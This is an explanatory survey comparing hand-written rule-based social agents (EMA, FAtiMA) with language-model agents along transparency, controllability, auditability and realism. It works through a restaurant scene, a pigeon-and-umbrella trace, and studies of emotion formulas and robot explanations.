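# Hand-built and learned social agents: transparency, control and auditability against realistic behaviour

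## Two ways to build a social agent and what it takes to inspect one

A social agent is a computer program that takes a social role towards people or other programs. Some have a face and a voice, such as the virtual interviewer with which adolescents rehearsed job interviews in the European project TARDIS. Others communicate only through text, such as a counselling chatbot. Others belong to a simulated population and never interact with users. *Understanding Social Interactions in the Era of LLMs* (Clavel, 2025) dates social and affective computing, the field behind this work, to the late 1990s.

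In theory-driven design, an author, often an instructor, a therapist or a researcher, writes the agent's beliefs, goals, emotions and rules by hand, following a theory of human behaviour. In data-driven design, a training algorithm derives the agent's behaviour from examples of what people have said and done. Some projects try both. *Agents through the ages* (Withanage Don, André and colleagues, 2026) describes UBIDENZ, a German project whose virtual agent supports mental-health patients after clinical treatment. Psychological experts selected the agent's replies because of safety concerns, and researchers are now also trying to learn suitable replies automatically.

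### A hungry customer, written by hand

*The Author's Journey* (Guimarães, Campos and colleagues, 2025) compares several systems for writing social agents using a small scene, which is enough to show what each kind of agent contains. John is hungry and goes to a restaurant. He asks the waiter for hot dogs, learns that the restaurant does not serve them, gets upset and leaves.

An author who builds John by hand has to supply roughly the following parts. The details combine pieces from more than one system.

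| Part | What the author writes | John in the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Entries in a store of facts about the world, the agent and other agents | John is hungry; John has money; John is in a restaurant |
| Goals | Outcomes, each with a number for its importance | Eating a hot dog has a positive value |
| Action rules | The conditions for an action, and its effects | John can eat an item if it is edible, he is hungry and he has at least one; afterwards he is no longer hungry |
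| Appraisal rules | What an event means for a goal | Ordering a hot dog helps the goal a little (0.2); "no hot dogs" defeats it (−1) |
| Dialogue | Lines, each with a stage of the conversation and a style | "I'm outta here" is a rude line for leaving |

When John enters the restaurant, the program adds a belief, his goal comes closer, and GAMYGDALA, an emotion engine for computer games, produces hope. The waiter's answer has a value of −1 for that goal, so John's hope turns to disappointment. In the FAtiMA toolkit, an open-source collection of tools for characters with emotions, an author can add a rule that selects rude lines when an agent's mood is low. John's parting words then come from the dialogue table.

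In this program, words such as "belief" and "hope" are labels for stored entries, and John doesn't have to feel anything. The labels matter to the author, who can point to the entry behind each step, but the author also had to think of each step beforehand. The dialogue table in *The Author's Journey* includes a line for ordering pizza, so John can ask for one. If the waiter offered soup, John would have no reply until somebody wrote one.

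The appraisal rules have their origin in psychology. Appraisal theory, which Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus pioneered in the 1960s, traces emotion to a judgement of what an event means for the person concerned. Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues, in *Appraisal theories of emotion*, describe appraisal as the process that picks out what in a person's surroundings matters for his or her well-being, and how much. An event matters in this sense when it satisfies or obstructs something the person cares about. Most versions of the theory split the judgement into a handful of variables:

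- goal relevance, or whether the event bears on a goal at all
- goal congruence, or whether it helps or hinders
- certainty
- agency, or who or what caused the event
- control, or what the person can do about it

John's news is relevant, unwelcome and certain. He may become angry if he holds the waiter responsible, or only sad if he holds nobody responsible. A customer who came in for coffee hears the same sentence and feels nothing in particular. People can therefore react differently to the same event, but appraisal theorists expect the link between appraisals and emotions to be stable.

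That stability is convenient for a programmer, who can write each stable link as a rule. The number of distinct emotions depends on how many variables the rules use and how many values each variable can take. Moors and colleagues point out that two variables with two values each can account for four emotions, whereas seven continuous variables can account for an unlimited number. Theorists disagree on the full list of variables, on whether their values are discrete or continuous, and on whether people process them in sequence, so a programmer has to decide. Many builders of emotional agents adopt the OCC model, named after Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, which derives emotions from how events, actions and objects compare with an agent's goals, standards and attitudes.

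### The same customer, learned from examples

A data-driven John has weights instead of an entry for hot dogs. Weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections in a neural network, and a training algorithm has adjusted them until the network's output resembled the human examples. Early agents of this type learned from fairly narrow records. One research team, for instance, collected utterances, situations and transitions from many encounters between people, and used them to train a robot that answered questions and also offered help unasked. Most current work uses language models.

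A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. The program splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers of calculation, each of which mixes in more of the context. The network then assigns a score z to every token in its vocabulary, and the program converts the scores into probabilities, normally with the formula pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). It picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how training sets the network's weights. In pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, and the algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake. In post-training, they train it further on chosen examples or reward the outputs that people prefer.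 Post-training enables a general text predictor to follow instructions or keep up a role.

To create John with such a model, a designer writes a few sentences saying that he is hungry, really wants a hot dog and is easily annoyed. The designer then adds the waiter's answer and lets the model continue. John may walk out, ask what else is on the menu or make a joke about it, and a second run may end differently because the program picks tokens partly at random. John will also respond to the soup, though nobody wrote that response and nobody can look up the rule behind it. The numbers that pass between the model's layers carry information about the situation, but people cannot read them directly, as *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) explains.

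### Transparency and complexity

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers used "interpretability" to mean several different things, mostly without defining it. He concluded that any claim about interpretability should first fix a specific meaning. We should therefore define the word before saying that the first John is interpretable and the second is not, and do the same for related terms.

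Transparency is the degree to which a system's workings are open to view. Lipton distinguishes three levels. Simulatability means that a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an explanation that makes sense on its own. Sources define the third level, algorithmic transparency, differently. Lipton applies the term to the training algorithm and asks, for example, whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a single solution. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, apply it to the process that leads from input to output, which must be open to mathematical analysis. Their definition suits social agents better, since a hand-built agent has no training algorithm to examine. Under their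 definition the levels are also nested, so a simulatable system is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent.

The John in the table is simulatable, meaning that a patient reader could work out his behaviour by hand. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, ran their experiments on the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has about 70 billion weights. A person who did one multiplication per weight, at one per second, would need more than 2,000 years to produce a single token. An individual weight also has no description like "John is hungry". Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accordingly classify multi-layer neural networks as failing at all three levels. Humans do no better, as Lipton notes, since nobody can inspect the procedure by which a real customer decides to leave.

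However, writing an agent as rules does not by itself make it simulatable. Lipton argues that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues likewise do not count very large rule sets as simulatable. Simulatability depends on complexity, meaning the number of parts in a design and the number of ways they interact.

Comme il Faut, an older system for social characters, shows how complexity builds up. Its influence rules add to or subtract from a character's wish to do something. One rule might add 3 to John's wish to greet the waiter if he is hungry and polite, and another might subtract 3 if the two are on bad terms. Each rule is easy to understand on its own. But suppose there are 200 of them, over 20 beliefs that can each be true or false. That makes 19,900 pairs of rules that might reinforce or cancel each other, and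 1,048,576 combinations of beliefs. Each action also changes some beliefs, which changes the totals for the next action. A reader can understand every rule and still be unable to predict what John will do, so the agent is decomposable but not simulatable.

It may still be easy to explain what he did last Friday. Lipton observes that a decision tree can be enormous even when the path through it for any one case is short. Something similar can be true of rules. If only four of the 200 applied that night, the explanation has four lines. A design can therefore make an agent easy to explain afterwards but hard to predict, or the reverse.

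### Interpretability, controllability and auditability

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand why a given input leads to a given output. Transparency usually helps, but a transparent system can still be hard to interpret, because interpretability also depends on the person. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues build their account of explanation around the audience for this reason. An appraisal rule that assigns a "desirability" of −1 may be obvious to a psychologist and obscure to a restaurant trainer. The FAtiMA toolkit's developers have studied whether the people who write such rules understand them.

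A learned agent's explanation of its own behaviour may be inaccurate. If asked why he left, the language-model John will probably give a sensible reason, but that reason is another prediction of text and need not describe the calculation that produced the exit. Lipton discusses an earlier system with the same weakness, in which one model chose the moves in a game and a separate model, trained on human players' explanations, explained them. Its explanations could be plausible and still misdescribe the choice. This is a serious problem for people who use agents to study human behaviour because, as Fan and colleagues stress, quite different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. John may leave because the network represents something like a frustrated goal, or because customers in stories often storm out.

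Controllability is the degree to which a designer can bring about a chosen change in behaviour without causing others. Suppose the designer of the hand-built John wants him to stay polite in restaurants. Deleting the rule that selects rude lines at low mood will achieve this, but the rule may also govern John at work and at home, in which case he will become polite there too. The designer of the learned John instead adds a sentence to his description saying that he stays courteous when refused. If he then stays courteous across repeated runs, he is controllable in that respect, though still opaque, because no one can say which weights are responsible. The designer can find out whether the new sentence has also made him less likely to leave only by running the scene many times.

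Fan and colleagues distinguish interpretability from what they call steerability, the ability to mute or amplify a chosen mechanism. Steerability is narrower than controllability, since a designer may accept the right behaviour from any mechanism. A social scientist who wants to know how risk-aversion affects a decision needs to increase risk-aversion itself.

Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can check, from records and tests, what an agent did, why, and what it could do. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the records side of this for language-model agents that send emails, query databases and make payments. It lists five things an auditor has to establish: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the record is trustworthy. A gap in any of them can spoil the audit. If a log shows that an agent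 queried a database but omits the query, the auditor cannot reconstruct what happened. If a policy requires a human's approval but the log has no field for approvals, the auditor cannot tell whether the policy was violated, however many events the log contains.

Good records are feasible. Nian and colleagues cite a system that checks each action before it happens and writes a signed, tamper-evident entry, with a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds. But they deliberately take the recorded action as their unit and leave aside the model's internal states. If a language-model John had perfect logs, an auditor would have every prompt, every token and the exact version of the model, and could prove that John insulted the waiter, when he did so and that nobody had altered the file. But the auditor still couldn't explain why John insulted the waiter that evening and not the evening before, so the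 agent would meet only part of the definition of auditability.

A hand-built John can also be hard to inspect. If his program keeps no log, an outsider can read its rules and still not know what he did on Tuesday. The rules do help with the last part of the definition, what the agent could do. For example, an auditor can read all nine lines of the restaurant's dialogue table. With a language model, the auditor has to sample outputs and can never be sure that the next run won't produce something new.

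### Realism

Realism is how closely an agent's behaviour matches that of people. Researchers commonly measure it by comparing the agent with data about human behaviour, preferably data its makers did not use in building it, or by asking people for ratings. Ratings by themselves measure believability, which is how convincing the agent seems, and this can differ from realism. Viewers may find a John who storms out more lifelike than one who shrugs and orders pizza, even if most real customers order pizza.

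An agent can match the most common response in human data and still misrepresent how people vary. Suppose that out of 100 disappointed customers, 60 order something else, 30 leave and 10 argue. An agent that always orders something else predicts a single customer's response correctly more often than not, but it is a poor model of customers in general because it leaves out the 40 who leave or argue. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) addresses this problem for groups of language-model agents. It compares their behaviour in bargaining games, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and similar tasks with published human results. It also cites earlier replications in which language models exaggerated the size of known effects and missed the spread of human responses in unpredictable ways.

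### The trade-off as stated in 2022

Manuel Guimarães and colleagues discussed most of these properties together in *Towards Explainable Social Agent Authoring tools* (2022), an earlier paper from the group behind the restaurant scene. They write that theory-driven systems give the author total control and produce sequences of behaviour that are "fully auditable". But the author has to imagine a wide range of social situations, turn intuitions into explicit rules and work with concepts unfamiliar outside the research field, and the effort grows quickly as characters are added. Data-driven systems could spare the author much of this work, but they need large sets of suitable examples and tend to repeat the biases in them. Deep learning also tends to give up transparency and interpretability for accurate prediction. Purely data-driven models of behaviour therefore "deny control to the user",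 and their sequences of behaviour cannot be audited.

Guimarães and colleagues themselves recommended a mixture of the two designs. Their examples of learned behaviour were robots trained on recorded encounters, assistants that estimated their rapport with a user, and programs that assembled stories. The language models of 2026 are much more capable, yet the contrast is almost unchanged. Withanage Don and colleagues write that rule-based agents offer interpretability, explicit control and verifiable guarantees of safety, but take a lot of authoring and degrade quickly outside the situations their authors planned for. They describe neural agents as flexible and varied, but hard to constrain and largely opaque when something goes wrong, which they consider especially troubling in healthcare and counselling. In the simulation of societies, *Separating Diagnosis from Control* (2026) likewise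 values hand-written agents because their rules make the modeller's assumptions explicit, and warns that decisions can no longer be traced to explicit rules once a language model sets a simulation's parameters directly.

According to the 2022 paper, theory-driven systems can produce rich and plausible behaviour if somebody does the necessary work. The usual version of the trade-off adds that hand-built agents behave less realistically than learned ones even when that work is done, which requires a separate argument.

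A hand-built agent that its own author cannot predict would be evidence against the first half of either version of the claim, and a learned agent that a designer can adjust precisely, or an outsider can check, would be evidence against the second half. Seven cases test the claim: the emotion model EMA; the FAtiMA toolkit; the counselling chatbot Woebot, with scripted and with generated replies; Centaur, a model trained on millions of human choices; simulated societies; attempts to read and steer emotion inside a language model; and agents that combine explicit decision rules with a language model.

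## EMA, an emotion model whose steps can be traced

John's author decided in advance that the answer "no hot dogs" was worth −1 to him. For an agent that meets many kinds of event, someone would have to write many such values. In *EMA*, Marsella and Gratch (2009) describe a program that instead calculates an event's value from the agent's preferences and its beliefs about cause and effect. EMA stands for "Emotion and Adaptation", also the title of a 1991 book by Richard Lazarus. Some virtual humans that train people in social skills have used this approach.

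### From a causal picture to an emotion

EMA stores the agent's view of past events, the present state of the world and possible futures as a network of statements and actions. Marsella and Gratch call this network the causal interpretation. A statement, such as "the umbrella is raised", is true or false and may have a utility, a number for how desirable or undesirable it is to the agent. An action has preconditions and effects, and links show where one action makes another possible or blocks it. Future actions and their effects also have probabilities, while the program treats the past and present as fully known.

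Perception, planning and language understanding all write to this picture, each at its own speed, while appraisal only reads it. A set of detectors runs over all the statements at the same time and keeps a record for each statement. The record holds the five appraisal variables listed earlier, which are named relevance, desirability, likelihood, causal attribution and controllability in EMA. A statement is relevant if it has any utility, in itself or through what it leads to. Its likelihood is 0 or 1 if it is about the past or present, and a probability if it is about the future. Controllability depends on whether the picture contains an action the agent could take to alter the outcome. EMA adds expectedness, which is low only if no known action could have caused the change, and changeability, which is whether some other cause could alter the outcome.

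In EMA, appraisal is always quick, and an emotion arrives late only because the thinking before it took time. Some psychologists instead propose two kinds of appraisal, one quick and automatic, the other slow and deliberate, to explain why people can jump at a noise but can also grow anxious after an hour's thought. Marsella and Gratch argue that these psychologists confuse appraisal with inference.

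The program then gives each record an emotion label according to a short table of rules.

| Pattern in the record | Label |
|---|---|
| Unexpected | Surprise |
| Desirable, likelihood below 1 | Hope |
| Desirable, likelihood 1 | Joy |
| Undesirable, likelihood below 1 | Fear |
| Undesirable, likelihood 1 | Sadness |
| Undesirable, another agent responsible, control not low | Anger |
| Undesirable for someone else, the agent itself responsible | Guilt |

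In the simplest form, the intensity of fear is the probability of the feared outcome, P, multiplied by the absolute value of its utility, U: fear = P × |U|.

An agent usually has many records at once, so the program must choose among them. It adds up the intensities of all records with the same label and compresses each total into the range from 0 to 1. The result is a mood, which changes slowly and isn't about anything in particular. The program then adds the mood's value for each label to the intensity of every record with that label. Suppose an event produces 0.4 of hope and 0.4 of fear in an agent whose mood contains 0.3 of hope and 0.6 of fear. The adjusted values are 0.7 and 1.0, so the agent responds to the fear.

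That response is called coping, and it works backwards from the emotion to the entries that produced it. Some strategies change what the agent attends to, by seeking or avoiding information. Others change its beliefs, by shifting the blame or by wishful thinking, which lowers the probability it assigns to a bad outcome. The agent may also change its preferences and care less about a threatened goal, or change its intentions by making a plan, asking for help, making amends, waiting, giving up or getting out of the way. EMA gives priority to acting on the problem when control is high and to waiting when the situation may change by itself. When neither is true, it adjusts beliefs or preferences. Each change alters the causal picture, so the detectors produce new appraisals and the cycle continues.

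The rules for coping have less theory behind them than the rules for appraisal. In *Evaluating the modeling and use of emotion in virtual humans*, Gratch and Marsella point out that psychological models of the effects of emotions are less precisely defined than models of their causes.

### The pigeon and the umbrella

During filming for a study of gesture, a pigeon flew in through the laboratory window. Within 2.6 seconds, an actor holding an umbrella raised her eyebrows, moved backwards, lifted the umbrella as if to hit the bird, lowered it, covered her mouth with her hand and then came forward again, apparently smiling. Marsella and Gratch interpret this as surprise, fear and aggression, followed by concern for the bird and relief. To reproduce the sequence in EMA, they wrote eight statements and seven actions.

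They give a 50% chance that the bird will attack, a 50% chance of injury if it does, and an 80% chance that the umbrella will stop the bird. They describe the utilities only in words, as a large negative value for the actor's own injury and a negative value for the bird's. The table below uses illustrative values of −0.8 and −0.3. It also assumes that from t7 the agent will carry out its plan to strike.

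| Time | Change in the causal picture | Chance of injury | Threat (chance × 0.8) | Emotion in the published account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | A sound without a known cause | No attack represented | 0 | Surprise |
| t3 | A bird is approaching | No attack represented | 0 | Surprise |
| t4 | The bird may attack, and is too close to hit | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.20 | Fear |
| t6 | The agent has backed away and can now strike | 0.25 | 0.20 | Anger |
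| t7 | The agent plans to strike | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.04 | Hope |
| t9 | The bird is stuck in the other actor's hair | 0 | 0 | Anger at the bird's injury |

At t1 the sound is unexpected, and surprise leads the agent to seek information. It turns towards the sound and registers the bird 200 milliseconds later. This second surprise leads it to infer what the bird might do, including a possible attack. The detectors immediately appraise the injury that would follow. The agent's only way to prevent it is to hit the bird with the umbrella, but the bird is too close for that to work. Control is therefore low, the emotion is labelled fear, and the preferred way of coping is avoidance.

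The agent runs, and after 300 milliseconds it is far enough away to use the umbrella. The danger is as large as before, but the agent's control is no longer low and the bird is responsible, so the published account has anger in place of fear. The agent starts to plan and finds that it can raise the umbrella and strike, a prospect it appraises as hope. At t9 the bird gets stuck and the chance of an attack drops to zero. The bird's injury is now certain, so it counts in full, at 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. The agent knows how to help the bird and abandons the umbrella to do so.

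This account does not fully match the rules at t6. The fear rule has no condition on control, so the possible injury still satisfies it, and the record should be labelled with both fear and anger. Marsella and Gratch allow one record to have several labels, but they write that anger replaces fear. Readers can find this small discrepancy only because the rules are visible.

### What an auditor can do with the trace

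An auditor who asks why the agent was afraid at t4 can trace the label in the record to a possible injury, then to a possible attack, and then to the belief that a bird was approaching. The auditor can then change an entry and run the scene again. If the chance of an attack is 10% instead of 50%, the threat at t4 falls from 0.20 to 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04. If the agent has no umbrella, it cannot strike, so control stays low and the fear does not turn into anger at t6. The film contains a rough counterpart to this test, because the other actor had no umbrella to strike with, though her face went through a seemingly identical sequence. If the bird's injury has a utility of zero, the injury becomes irrelevant and the agent has no reason to help at t9.

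Each of these tests requires one edit, but the edit may have several effects. Making the attack less likely also weakens the anger and gives the agent less reason to plan a strike, because all the appraisals are based on the same picture of the situation. A designer who wants to reduce only the fear would have to find another entry to change. In the terms defined earlier, EMA is highly interpretable in this scene, and controllable with some care.

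The trace also ends early, at choices Marsella and Gratch made by hand. EMA had no general procedure for inferring another agent's intentions, so they wrote a special rule that adds the attack to the agent's interpretation of events. They set the delay of 200 milliseconds after studying the video, and they marked running away as an action that avoids attacks. An auditor who traces the agent's fear back to its source finds only that Marsella and Gratch expected people to fear a bird in that position. This helps the auditor assign responsibility but explains little about fear.

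Coping can also hide the origin of a belief from an auditor. Suppose the agent cannot control the threat and resorts to wishful thinking, which lowers its estimate of an attack from 50% to 40% and reduces the threat value to 0.16. An auditor who sees only the current entries will find a belief of 40% and a matching level of fear, with no sign that the earlier fear produced the belief. The auditor therefore needs a history of the changes, a problem Nian and colleagues also describe for language-model agents. That history grows quickly, since 2.6 seconds of behaviour already took fifteen hand-written statements and actions.

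### Explanations from goals, beliefs and emotions

A program can also turn such entries into explanations for the people who use it. In *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, Kaptein (2020) arranged a robot's reasoning as a tree, with the main goal at the top, sub-goals below it and actions at the bottom. The robot's beliefs determine which branch it follows. To explain an action, the program reports either the goal or the belief directly above it.

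Kaptein tested belief-based and goal-based explanations at a camp for children with diabetes. A small humanoid robot presented nine actions to 19 children and 19 parents, who chose the explanation that best helped them understand each action. In one example, the robot told a boy called Jimmy to take dextrose when his blood sugar was too low. The robot's belief was that Jimmy did not yet know how to correct his blood sugar, and its goal was to teach him to cope. The median child chose the goal for 67% of the actions and the median parent for 78%. Both groups significantly preferred goals, and the parents' preference was stronger than the children's (p = 0.042). The study measured which explanations people preferred, but did not test whether they understood the robot better.

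Explanations of this kind could help in reviewing a training exercise. After a simulated fire, a trainee could ask why a virtual colleague had left the building, and the program would read the answer from its tree. Kaptein summarises three earlier studies of explanations drawn from goal trees, two about firefighting and one about cooking. Participants who knew the domain preferred explanations that cited goals, while lay participants preferred ones that cited beliefs. An instructor might therefore want different explanations for recruits and experienced crews, although Kaptein treats expertise only as a possible reason for the difference in preferences.

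People often explain one another's behaviour by emotions as well as by goals and beliefs. Kaptein tested whether they also do this for robots, by showing online participants films of a distressing conversation and analysing the answers of 547 of them. In the films, a human actor or a humanoid robot responded in one of seven coping styles, taken from work by Susan Folkman and Lazarus, and participants explained in writing why the character had reacted that way. A word-counting program gave the explanations an average emotion score of 9.4 for the human and 7.4 for the robot, a significant but small difference of 0.28 standard deviations. About 72% of the explanations of the robot contained some emotional language, compared with 79% for the human. Participants could recognise the style of escaping from or avoiding the problem in the human actors but not in the robot.

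In a longer study, 48 children with diabetes used a health application with a virtual robot for two and a half to three months. The robot alternated between explanations that stated a goal ("I want you to learn..."), explanations that added emotion ("It would make me happy if you learn...") and no explanations. The children followed the robot's suggestions more often when it gave no explanations, although Kaptein had expected explanations to motivate them. The other measures, such as how long the children continued with a quiz, showed no effect.

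The explanations in this last study were also weaker than they sounded. An activity often served several goals, and the program named one at random. The emotional phrases came from templates, not from a model that had calculated that the robot would be happy. A child could not have known this from the wording. Like the language-model John, a hand-built agent can give a plausible reason that does not describe how it made its decision. Its developers can at least prevent this by linking the explanation to the entry that produced the action.

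### Whether the account is true of people

An EMA trace can show why the program assigned fear at t4, but not why the actor moved backwards. Marsella and Gratch call the statements and actions in the bird scene their "best guess" at what was going on in the actor's mind, and say that many other encodings are possible.

Rival theories can explain the same film. In Klaus Scherer's theory, appraisals follow a fixed order, from relevance through implications and coping potential to social norms. That order correctly produces surprise, then fear, then an aggressive stance, then concern for the bird. Smith and Kirby's theory, which combines fast associations with slower reasoning, also fits. Marsella and Gratch acknowledge that models with several interacting processes are hard to refute, because a modeller can adjust the interactions until the timing is right. The millisecond delays in EMA, their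 own model, have the same problem because they are free parameters.

The program and the woman also clearly differ at t9, where the program produces anger but she appeared to be concerned for the bird. This happens because guilt is the only emotion about harm to others in the program's table of rules. Marsella and Gratch propose extra rules for fear on another's behalf, which might stay inactive while the other is still a threat. The program's transparency allowed them to locate the fault and propose this repair, but they could only discover the fault by comparing the program with a person.

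More systematic comparisons have given mixed support. In earlier tests, people imagined stressful situations that developed over time and reported how they would feel and cope. Marsella and Gratch report that the answers fit EMA's predictions well. The tests also led them to revise EMA's emotion rules, which originally came from the OCC model. They made anger depend on control, which brought the rules closer to Lazarus's theory. However, people who imagine an event may report what people are supposed to feel.

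*Assessing the validity of appraisal-based models of emotion* (Gratch, Marsella and colleagues, 2009) therefore used a real game with money at stake. The researchers recruited 107 people in Los Angeles and analysed data from 101. Each participant played Battleship, in which players try to sink each other's hidden ships, against someone presented as another participant. This opponent worked for the researchers, watched the board through a hidden camera and controlled the hits and misses, so that 53 of the 101 won and 48 lost. At the start, in the middle and at the end, players rated their emotions, their chance of winning and how much they wanted to win. On average, they put their chance of winning at 55% at the start. This rose to 76% for those who were ahead and fell to 27% for those who were behind.

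The researchers then compared several formulas from existing emotion programs. One family, which includes EMA's rule for hope and fear, multiplies utility and probability:

intensity = a × Uᵖ × P^q + b

Here U is the desire to win and P is the chance of winning. For fear and sadness, 1 − P replaces P. a, b, p and q are free parameters, and EMA's simple product corresponds to a = p = q = 1 and b = 0. Another family adds utility and probability instead of multiplying them. r² measures the fit of each, with 1 being a perfect fit.

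| Formula | Hope | Fear | Joy | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Addition | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Multiplication was best for all four emotions. For fear, the fitted exponents were 0.98 and 1.21, reasonably close to EMA's values of 1. A formula based on the change in probability since the last measurement did worse than predicting the average.

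The results are less favourable to EMA for joy and sadness. EMA produces joy only when a good outcome is certain, and a threshold of this kind fitted the ratings less well than gradual multiplication, though the statistically significant changes in joy and sadness during the game did match a threshold. Gratch and colleagues suggest that players felt a small joy each time they sank a ship, which would make a threshold look gradual. They note that EMA would do the same if its author represented each ship as a goal. This may well be right, but it also means that the author can make the rule fit unfavourable data by choosing different goals.

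The high r² values should also be read with caution. The researchers divided players into four groups by how much they wanted to win and fitted the curves to group averages at five stages of winning and losing. With about twenty averages and four adjustable parameters per emotion, an r² of 0.92 does little to show how well the formula would predict one person's fear. The researchers had also designed EMA, and they relied on players' self-reports. Most importantly, the players supplied the utilities and probabilities themselves. The study therefore supports one step in EMA, the multiplication, but does not show whether people build anything like its causal picture.

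Marsella later compared this tradition with language models. In *What's Next in Affective Modeling?*, Yongsatianchot, Theill-Madsen and Marsella (2023) gave GPT-4 short scenes about a spectator at a match. In one task, GPT-4 had to infer from the spectator's emotion which team he supported. It answered all 22 questions about football correctly, but got eight of 30 wrong for Quidditch, the fictional sport in the Harry Potter novels. It corrected all eight after the researchers asked it how many points a certain catch was worth. The researchers also judged its answers correct on all 24 questions that asked it to predict the spectator's emotions.

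Yongsatianchot and colleagues believe that GPT-4 "far exceeds any existing computational models" at predicting emotion across a wide range of tasks, though they did not run EMA or any other model on the same scenes. Part of GPT-4's advantage is that nobody had to write statements and actions for Quidditch. They consider it a crucial weakness that nobody fully understands how GPT-4 reaches its answers, and they speculate that it may have learned something like appraisal variables. They expect language models to become the crucial component for processing emotion in virtual characters, but not to replace research on the mechanisms of human emotion, which they still consider necessary for a deeper understanding.

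## FAtiMA, and whether authors understand the rules they write

EMA calculates how bad an event is from the agent's plans and beliefs. In the FAtiMA Toolkit, the author enters that judgement directly as a number attached to the event. This makes the program easier to follow, but the author has to know what the number means. *Towards Explainable Social Agent Authoring tools* notes that researchers assumed authors had this knowledge, because the concepts come from established psychological theories, and that nobody had tested the assumption on the people who write the rules.

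FAtiMA began in 2005 as the software behind FearNot!, a game in which children practised dealing with bullying. Its developers later added models of empathy, psychological drives and culture, which made it so complicated that they had to let users switch modules off. *FAtiMA Toolkit* (Mascarenhas, Guimarães and colleagues, 2021) describes the present version, a set of separate libraries with an editor for people who do not write code. FAtiMA is still in use. *GRETA* (2025) presents a virtual-character platform that uses FAtiMA rules to decide when a character should touch the user. The rules first select what the character will communicate, then check whether its rapport with the user makes touch acceptable.

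### John's rules

Here is part of John's restaurant scene in the toolkit's notation. The form follows the examples in *FAtiMA Toolkit*, but the names and numbers are illustrative.

```
BELIEFS
Hungry(John) = True
Edible(HotDog) = True
Has(HotDog) = 0

ACTION RULE
Action: Eat
Target: [item]
Priority: 1
Conditions: Hungry(SELF) = True
            Edible([item]) = True
            Has([item]) > 0

APPRAISAL RULE
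Event: Event(Action-End, Waiter, Speak(OrderResponse, Leave, -, -), SELF)
Target: SELF
Appraisal variables: Desirability = -5
Conditions: Hungry(SELF) = True
```

Words in square brackets are variables, and SELF stands for the agent whose rules the program is running. To find out whether John can eat, the program looks for a value for [item] that makes all three conditions true. A hot dog is edible, but John has none, so the rule produces no action. If the waiter brings soup, and the author has listed soup as edible, John can eat it without a new rule.

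When several actions are possible, the program ranks them by priority. It lowers the priority if John is unsure of a belief that the rule depends on. If he is 60% certain that the thing on his plate is edible, a priority of 1 becomes 0.6.

The appraisal rule applies when the waiter finishes saying that there are no hot dogs. A desirability of −5 produces distress, with an intensity proportional to the number. If the intensity exceeds John's threshold for distress, the emotion becomes active and then fades. It also lowers his mood, which the program stores as a number from −10 to 10. An author can make John touchy by giving him a low threshold, or sulky by making his distress fade slowly.

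The toolkit takes its emotions from the OCC model, which distinguishes 22 types. The author fills in up to five appraisal variables, and their combination determines the type of emotion.

| Variables the author fills in | Emotions that can result |
|---|---|
| Desirability | Joy, distress |
| Desirability and desirability for others | Happy-for, gloating, resentment, pity |
| Praiseworthiness | Pride and shame (own actions); admiration and reproach (other people's) |
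| Like | Love, hate |
| Desirability and praiseworthiness | Gratification, remorse, gratitude, anger |
| Goal probability | Hope, fear, satisfaction, fears-confirmed, relief, disappointment |

Anger therefore needs two entries. John will be angry only if the author also marks the waiter's behaviour as blameworthy. If the author fills in desirability alone, John will be distressed instead.

The last row of the table can also mislead an author. Each goal has a likelihood between 0 and 1, and changes in it produce emotions. A fall from 0.8 to 0.5 produces fear, and a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 produces disappointment. If John was fairly sure of getting his hot dog and the likelihood drops from 0.8 to 0, the program generates both disappointment and a stronger "fears-confirmed", although John was never afraid. An author who reads that label as ordinary English may well think something has gone wrong.

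Authors control only the first half of this process, which gives an event values for the variables. The toolkit's code then turns those values into emotions. Mascarenhas and colleagues say they took some liberties in this second half, because the OCC model has no exact equations for things such as intensity. An author's rules therefore don't fully explain why John's distress is stronger than his disappointment.

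### From mood to speech

John's lines are in a separate table. Three of the nine entries that Guimarães and colleagues wrote for the scene are, in summary:

| What the speaker says | Style | Current state | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| John asks for a hot dog | None set | Order | OrderResponse |
| The waiter replies that they have run out | None set | OrderResponse | Leave |
| John announces that he is off | Rude | Leave | End |

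The table lists what anyone could say at each stage, and the agent's rules choose among the options. One general rule, with priority 1, allows an agent to speak any line that fits the current state. A second rule makes John rude when he is in a bad mood:

```
Action: Speak([current], [next], [meaning], Rude)
Target: [person]
Priority: 2
Conditions: DialogueState([person]) = [current]
            ValidDialogue([current], [next], [meaning], Rude) = True
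            Mood(SELF) < 0
```

After the refusal, John's mood is below zero, so the second rule outranks the first and he leaves with the rude line. The published table has only one line for leaving, so the general rule would select the same line for a cheerful John, although it would be natural to conclude that he was rude because he was upset. An author who wants him to leave politely has to write a polite line, and deleting the mood rule will not help. Anyone can check this by reading a few rows, but they have to read the rules and the table together.

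The toolkit helps authors with some of these checks. Its dialogue editor searches the conversation's states, reports which are unreachable and counts the endings. A simulator lets the author play any character, and an inspector shows which rules are active. However, a line can be reachable in the table and still never occur because no rule selects it. To detect this, Mascarenhas and colleagues planned to replace the user with a second program, run the conversation automatically and estimate how likely each state is, which is close to how a designer would test a language model.

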